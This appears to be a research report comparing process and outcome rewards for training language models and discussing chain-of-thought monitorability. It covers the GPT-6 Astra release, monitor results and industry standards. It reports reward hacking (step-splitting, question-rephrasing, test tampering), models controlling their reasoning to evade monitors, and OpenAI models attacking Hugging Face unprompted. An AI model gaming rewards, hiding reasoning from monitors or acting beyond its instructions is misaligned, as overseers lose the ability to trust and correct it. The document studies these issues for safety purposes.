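Of 3,000 failed attempts, 88% had at least one correct step to save before the first error, and on average the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. The team also took 30 problems from the 2025 AIME competition and found eight that a model had failed in all 32 attempts but could solve when it continued from the correct opening of one of those failures. The model had 32 new tries from each opening, or up to 1,024 per problem, which makes this result less striking.

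VPPO did better than outcome rewards on all three models. The figures are average accuracy on the eight benchmarks:

| Model | Outcome only | Weighted average | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

The models also kept more ways of solving problems. With VPPO, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 59.9% of the AIME problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 53.3% with outcome rewards. The other two models gained 2.5 to 3.5 points.

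Under this scheme, the PRM only scores attempts that reach a wrong answer, so it can't penalise an unfamiliar method that succeeds. It can still do harm when a new method fails, as most new methods do at first. If the PRM mistakes a valid but unfamiliar step for the first error, that step and everything after it lose credit. On a problem where all four attempts fail a third of the way through, text after the supposed error gets −0.167, while outcome rewards would have left it at zero. The PRM therefore has the most influence on problems the model can't yet solve, which is where a new method would be most useful.

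In earlier tests, the Qwen PRM that Liu, Yu and colleagues used was more likely to accept a wrong step than to reject a correct one, so it would credit too much of a failed attempt more often than too little.

The model also learned to exploit the scheme. The training setup recognised steps by labels such as "Step 3", so the model split large steps into many small ones and received credit for more of the text before the error. The team stopped this by withholding credit from the last part of that text, over a stretch as long as the original question. They chose that length because it worked best.

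### Rewarding progress towards the answer

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, dropped the idea that a step should look correct. They point out that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on the way to an answer. Their reward depends on whether a step makes success more likely for a separate model, called the prover, that finishes the solution from that point. The credit for step $t$ is

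$$Q_t + \alpha\,(P_t - P_{t-1})$$

where $Q_t$ is the trained model's own chance of reaching the right answer after the step, $P_t$ is the prover's chance, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the prover's progress.

The prover has to be a different model because using the trained model's own progress gives the same updates as outcome rewards. It also has to be of middling ability. A weak prover fails from everywhere and a very strong one succeeds from everywhere, so neither can tell a useful step from a useless one. One way to make a prover is to let the original model try $K$ times and keep the best attempt. If a step raises the model's chance on a single try from 10% to 20%, the prover's chance changes like this:

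| Tries, $K$ | Before the step | After the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 4 | 34% | 59% | 25 points |
| 32 | 97% | 99.9% | 3 points |

In their search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, four tries worked best and 32 were too many.

Training with progress rewards raised the accuracy of models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by more than 7 points over training with a learned outcome reward. The smaller model needed a sixth as much training to match the accuracy it reached with the outcome reward. The best prover for both was the original 2-billion-parameter model, which the models in training soon surpassed. A prover can therefore be useful without matching the ability of the model it helps train, which is more than critics of process supervision would expect from a weak judge.

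The team also tried rewarding a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. The model learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve a problem from a restatement of it, so each restatement scored well.

No person judges the steps here, so human taste can't rule out a new method, but training can still discourage a method that the prover can't use well. Suppose a conventional first step gives the trained model a 50% chance of success and raises the prover's chance by 20 points. An unfamiliar step gives the trained model a 60% chance but lowers the prover's chance by 40 points because the prover can't build on it. The credits are $0.5 + 0.2\alpha$ and $0.6 - 0.4\alpha$, so training favours the better step only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.17. This formula gives the unfamiliar step no credit if the prover recovers later in the solution.

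### Learning step rewards from answers alone

PRIME gets step rewards from outcome labels without a prover. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, start with two copies of the model. They freeze one as a reference and train the other as a scorer. The score of a whole solution is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the scorer finds it than the reference does, and training pushes this score up for right solutions and down for wrong ones. Since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the score divides into one reward per token:

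$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{scorer}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{reference}}(y_t)}$$

Both probabilities depend on the earlier text. The team sets $\beta = 0.05$, so a token with a probability of 0.6 under the scorer and 0.3 under the reference gets a reward of about 0.035. At the start, the two copies assign each token the same probability, so every token reward is zero. After each batch of attempts, the team updates the scorer with the same right-or-wrong labels used to train the model, and adds the token rewards to the outcome reward.

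After 240 updates, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 41.0% on seven maths and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the same model trained on outcomes alone. It needed 40% as many updates to reach the same outcome reward in training, though each update took 680 seconds, compared with 531 for outcome-only training.

Keeping the scorer up to date was essential. The team also tried a PRM that it had trained in advance on 500,000 extra examples and then left fixed. This PRM was good at telling right solutions from wrong ones at first, but it got steadily worse as the model's writing moved away from the PRM's training data, while the updated scorer got better. PROGRS and VPPO both use fixed PRMs, so a longer training run could expose them to the same problem.

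When a method starts to succeed under PRIME, its solutions count as correct examples in the scorer's next update, which soon changes how the scorer rates the method. A fixed PRM that gave the method low scores would keep doing so. PRIME's scorer could still rate a rare method too low until it has been trained on enough successes.

Step labels may add little once a scorer has learned from outcomes. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of scorer, found no further improvement from also training it on step labels. Those labels came from the Math-Shepherd dataset, which estimates them automatically, so careful human labels might still help. Some methods that avoid step labels reintroduce human solutions. For example, SPARE, which is covered in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, uses a reference solution to guide its step scores, which could restore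 a preference for the reference's method.

Progress rewards and PRIME nearly remove the limit that critics describe, but they give up most of the oversight. Both credit a step for leading to the right answer, even if a person couldn't follow the step or wouldn't accept it. If an agent passes its tests by tampering with them, both methods will reward the steps that made the tampering work. VPPO has the same weakness because it never examines attempts that reach the right answer. All four schemes also need checkable answers, which forecasting and policy often lack.

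### Choosing which steps to judge

A developer could have people approve only some of the reasoning steps. One proposal is to choose steps where the model gave similar probabilities to several continuations or where the judge's score is uncertain. Mistakes are probably more common at these steps, so experts with limited time would catch more of them.

For new methods, the steps that the judge is unsure about are the worst ones to supervise, since an unfamiliar step is likely to be among them. A developer who wanted to protect unfamiliar steps would use a step score only when the judge was confident. The PRM in PROGRS would make this possible, because it gives a low, a middle and a high estimate for each step, though the method uses only the middle one. Ignoring the scores of steps with a wide gap between the low and high estimates would protect many unfamiliar steps, but it would also protect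 errors that the judge found hard to assess. It wouldn't help when a judge was confidently wrong, as the first commentators on AlphaGo's move 37 may have been.

Another proposal, much like how MONA already works, is to judge only steps that act on the outside world, such as sending a message, spending money or running a program. An agent may write thousands of words of reasoning for each such action, so people would have far less to check. Software can also pick out these steps without interpreting their content, because they have to pass through a tool.

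Judging only actions leaves more room for new ideas in the reasoning, but only if the judge can make sense of the resulting action. Byrnes's aeroplane designer would still need approval to ask a supplier how it tempers its bolts. In pure mathematics there are no outside actions before the final answer, so judging only actions becomes answer-only training. An action can also look harmless when its effect comes later, as the summaries did in the loan test.

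### Judging only the write-up

A developer can also leave the reasoning alone and judge only the explanation that the user sees. *DeepSeek-R1* is a partial example. For general requests, DeepSeek trained one reward model to score helpfulness and another to score safety. It applied the helpfulness model only to the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. It applied the safety model to the whole response, including the reasoning, because harmful content might appear anywhere in it.

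DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. Its earlier model V3 compared each pair four times, and the company kept only pairs with a clear difference. It trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. For maths, programming and logic, DeepSeek still used rules that checked the answer, so neither the helpfulness model nor the safety model scored the reasoning on those problems.

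Judging only the summary didn't fully protect the reasoning. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. DeepSeek describes this as reward hacking and used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates. The same model writes the reasoning and the summary, so training on the summary can also change the reasoning.

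Using separate models, as in the solver and translator scheme, avoids that problem, but the write-up may then include reasons that the solver never used.

### Designs that gave no useful signal

Other researchers found schemes that worked, but Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, tried many and found none effective. They trained three Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on two kinds of puzzle. In one, the model had to work out the price of a dish from a chain of statements such as "four crab cakes cost 68 dollars more than three spaghetti carbonaras". In the other, it had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of logical rules. About half the puzzles in each set lacked the information needed for an answer, and the model was supposed to recognise this.

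With outcome rewards alone, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" to every price puzzle, which is right exactly half the time. The team then tried to fix this with process rewards, and varied the design in several ways:

- They divided the reasoning into steps by sentence, by line or by explicit tags.
- They gave the answer an outcome reward and the reasoning a separate process reward, or gave the reasoning a weighted mixture of the two.
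- They scored steps with a language model as judge, by checking intermediate values against the correct ones, or by measuring how uncertain the model was.

None of these designs gave any of the models a useful signal on either kind of puzzle. A judge's bias against unfamiliar steps can't explain all the failures, because some of the designs only checked whether the model had calculated the right prices. The team found that even a plausible reward for one kind of puzzle didn't suit the other. It describes these attempts in a short appendix without giving scores, so it's unclear how badly they failed, and larger models might have done better.

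Adding a correct worked solution to each group of attempts did help. The 1.7-billion-parameter model then solved 99.3% of the price puzzles, and the other two solved 60.6% and 65.7%. The method restricts the model more than most process rewards would, because it pulls the model towards one way of searching for the answer.

PROGRS also outperformed some simpler designs in its team's tests. With four attempts per problem, it reached 74.1% on MATH, compared with 65.7% for giving each step its own reward and 63.0% for discarding solutions whose step scores looked incoherent. A model can't learn from a successful solution that the filter removes, so filtering isn't necessarily gentler than penalising.

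### Who decides which steps matter

A rule for choosing steps can fail in the same way as a judge. PURE, the method from *Stop Summation*, concentrates on the step with the lowest score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that every step up to and including that one receives its score, and later steps receive nothing from the PRM. If four steps score 0.98, 0.98, 0.40 and 0.98, the first three each receive 0.40. This is sensible if the third step is a mistake. If it is a valid idea absent from the PRM's training data, the rule lowers the scores of the steps that led to the most original step in the solution.

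Choosing the important steps well takes much of the skill needed to solve the problem. Someone who could pick out the decisive line in the model's work on the unit distance conjecture would already understand much of the solution. The more workable schemes avoid this judgment. VPPO uses the final answer to choose which attempts to examine, and a scheme for outside actions uses software to choose.

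Random checks avoid it too, and they keep some oversight of attempts that succeed. Suppose a judge checks a few randomly chosen steps out of ten, and the solution earns a reward only if the answer is right and every checked step passes. The familiar and new routes are the same as before. Two cheats each contain one bad step, which the judge always rejects if it comes up, and nine familiar ones. One cheat gets the rewarded answer 60% of the time and the other 90%. The table gives the expected rewards, using invented success and approval rates:

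| Steps checked | Familiar route | New route | Weaker cheat | Stronger cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

Partial supervision works against the weaker cheat but not the stronger one. Checking two to four steps makes the weaker cheat less rewarding than the familiar route, while the new route remains more rewarding than both. Four checks are too few to deter the stronger cheat, and with five the new route also becomes less rewarding than the familiar one.

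Improving the judge would help more than changing how many steps it checks. If the judge approved 95% of unfamiliar steps instead of 85%, checking five steps would give the new route 0.70, compared with 0.45 for the familiar route. The stronger cheat would stay at 0.41. Even if the judge checked all ten steps, the new route would still beat the familiar one, 0.54 to 0.41.

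## Whether competing developers will pay for readable reasoning

A developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable may lose customers to one that doesn't. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the clearest case so far of a leading developer releasing a more capable model whose reasoning is harder to monitor. No company commitment or government rule made by December 2026 appears to set a legal minimum for how readable reasoning must be.

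### Why a small cost can matter

In experiments, readable reasoning has lowered accuracy by between zero and about 35 percentage points. Even a loss near the bottom of that range could matter, because the developer bears all of it but shares the benefit of fewer undetected failures with everyone else.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each earn 5 when both keep their models' reasoning readable. A developer that gives this up takes 2 from its rival by selling a better or cheaper model. It also raises the risk of a failure that nobody sees coming, which costs each of them 1.5. (These figures are invented.)

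| | B keeps reasoning readable | B gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps reasoning readable | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 1.5, B earns 5.5 |
| A gives it up | A earns 5.5, B earns 1.5 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

A earns 0.5 more by giving up readable reasoning, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both give it up and end up with 2 each, instead of the 5 each they would get if both kept it. A fine of more than 0.5 for giving it up would change both decisions. A larger risk would too, since a developer that expected to lose more than 2 from its own unreadable model would keep the model readable out of self-interest.

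Developers get some private benefit from readable reasoning. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

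### Whether either approach entrenches itself

In their 2022 essay for Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that process and outcome training both tend to become entrenched, outcome training much more strongly.

An AI system for reviewing medical studies might have separate parts that search for papers, screen them and summarise those that pass. At first, each part has a job that a person can check. The developer then trains all the parts together to raise a score based on how often users like the final summary. The score goes up, but the search part may now return whatever papers help the summariser score well, whether or not they are a good set. Nobody can then judge one part without the others, and returning the parts to their original jobs would lower the score.

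A process-based system could resist this if one part reviewed every proposed change and rejected any that blurred the parts' roles, even those that improved results. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that this protection is narrower. It works only within a single system and needs a fairly clear line between parts with a defined role and parts without one.

One reader of the essay doubted that process training would entrench itself, because the people maintaining the system would have to add the rule that protects the parts' roles, and they would be under strong pressure to train for results instead. The reader thought process-based systems were more likely to win by being cheaper. A company building a robot arm could combine a general vision network with a general movement network and share the cost of training them with many other products. But that advantage depends on training costing more than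 running the model, and people can't necessarily follow the reasoning of general-purpose parts.

The history of AI also supports the objection. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that systems trained end to end replaced more structured ones in vision and language. They hoped that trouble with early advanced AI would persuade people to supervise process in the most important uses, if the methods were ready. The Hugging Face attack was trouble of that kind, but it didn't lead OpenAI to reward approved steps. Two months later, *An Alien Mind*, by the company's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), still described a policy of training on outcomes and leaving the reasoning unsupervised. That policy helps with oversight only while the model does its important reasoning in text.

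### How Astra does more before it writes

An ordinary language model runs through its layers only once for each word, so it has to do longer calculations in writing. A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, runs a block of its layers several times before it writes the next word, so more of the work happens inside the model and less of it appears as text.

For example, a hypothetical model has 100 layers and runs 40 of them three times, so each word gets 180 layers of processing. A calculation that needs 1,800 layers in sequence would take at least 18 words without the loop and 10 with it. With enough repetitions, the model could finish the calculation before writing anything.

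Looping lets a developer get better performance from a model of a given size. Kahn reports that, in studies, looped transformers have matched ordinary ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power, though these studies didn't measure Astra. Unwritten reasoning is also harder for rivals to copy by training their own models on it, which gives a developer a second commercial reason to accept it.

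Two days before the release, the news outlet The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. Pachocki didn't deny the report, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). He replied that the depth of Astra's computation, meaning how much it can do before it has to write something, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's model from 2023. That suggests Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning on hard problems. Pachocki didn't say how many times Astra repeats its layers, or how much accuracy or computing power OpenAI gained by repeating them. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's reply. Pachocki has said that the company will share more about the architecture in future.

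### What OpenAI measured

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, but it was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had a second model read Astra's chain of thought, its actions or both, and then answer questions about what Astra had done.

- Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the overall gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that often left out what the monitor needed. Some were nearly empty.
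- Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol.
- Monitors that saw everything generally did worse on Astra.

OpenAI also tested how well each model could follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase. OpenAI prefers low scores, because a model that can't control its chain of thought probably can't disguise it. In chains of thought 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI told it to avoid detection, but OpenAI found no evidence that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

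OpenAI released the model anyway, mainly because its tests showed better behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the monitor that raised the flags relied on chains of thought, the two results aren't independent, because a model that writes less gives the monitor less to flag.

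### OpenAI's defence

Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought is "progressively diminishing", and gives three causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these exchanges, which blurs the line around the reasoning it wants to leave alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and controlling it.
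- Better pretraining makes models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

Recurrent depth isn't on the list. In his reply to The Information's report, Pachocki said the downward trend didn't depend on changes in architecture. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, as does better pretraining. It also found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. OpenAI had been more optimistic in December 2025, when it found no meaningful loss of monitorability during two large training runs.

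If Pachocki is right about the causes, avoiding recurrent depth would not be enough to keep reasoning readable. A developer might also have to forgo better pretraining, and would give up more with each generation of models.

OpenAI has made some sacrifices to keep its models' reasoning useful for oversight. It hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look acceptable and secondarily to make the model harder to copy. With Astra, it extended automated monitoring to all outside use that involves tools, at what it calls significant computing cost. These measures help OpenAI use the reasoning Astra writes down, but they don't make Astra write down more of it.

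### The worry about precedent

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst single development for AI safety to date. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications.

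Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the paper recommended that developers create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results and their limitations, and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI published detailed results for Astra, including unflattering ones, but outsiders can't tell how much weight it gave them. The recommendations set no minimum level of monitorability, so a developer can follow all three and still release a less monitorable model.

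Critics also disagree about what a red line should forbid. Many technical experts would limit how much processing a model can do before it writes something. A model that runs its 128 layers eight times does as much sequential processing as an ordinary model with 1,024 layers, and may be no harder to monitor. The LessWrong post *categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* argues for banning all reasoning that loops back without passing through text, because a ban is easier to state and enforce than a limit. It compares this ban to the taboo on nuclear weapons, which covers even those less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Nobody has agreed on a number for a processing limit, and developers don't publish how many layers their best models have, so outsiders can't check a claim like Pachocki's.

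Astra changed the architecture but not the step rewards, and OpenAI's policy was already to leave the reasoning unsupervised. The release therefore shows that a leading developer will accept less monitorable reasoning in exchange for a more capable model, but it doesn't show how much step supervision would reduce accuracy. If anything, it makes frontier developers look less likely to adopt step supervision voluntarily, since OpenAI accepted a loss of monitorability even though it calls monitorability a core goal of its research.

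### Commitments and rules up to December 2026

OpenAI has made the most direct commitment. In Astra's system card, it promises not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The promise doesn't apply to other developers, and it constrains OpenAI very little, because OpenAI doesn't name the limit and can decide for itself when it has reached it and whether the exception applies.

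The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets firmer duties for companies that choose to sign it, including OpenAI. According to The Next Web, they must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, with five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test. As The Next Web describes it, this duty doesn't require companies to keep reasoning readable, since a model that reasoned entirely without text would still produce inputs and outputs to submit.

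In the United States, six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Auditors with access to a model's design could check claims about its depth that outsiders now have to trust, but a voluntary accord can't by itself stop a company from releasing a model with unreadable reasoning.

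A shared standard may come from the industry. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees US brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies plan to run it without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. Such a body could set a common minimum for monitorability, but without legal backing it would bind only the companies that joined, and they could still lose customers to a company that didn't.

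The body would have a test to start from. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released most of the datasets OpenAI uses, along with code for its main score. The score is the share of cases with a given property that a monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. For example, a monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of innocent behaviour scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. A standard could require a minimum score without dictating a model's architecture. Developers might then train models to do well on the published tests without making them easier to monitor elsewhere, so the body would also need secret tests.

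There would be less need for enforcement if developers could keep reasoning readable with less loss of performance. The training method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* can repair damaged chains of thought. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. If it worked on the most capable models with little loss of accuracy, developers would have much less to gain by giving up readable reasoning.
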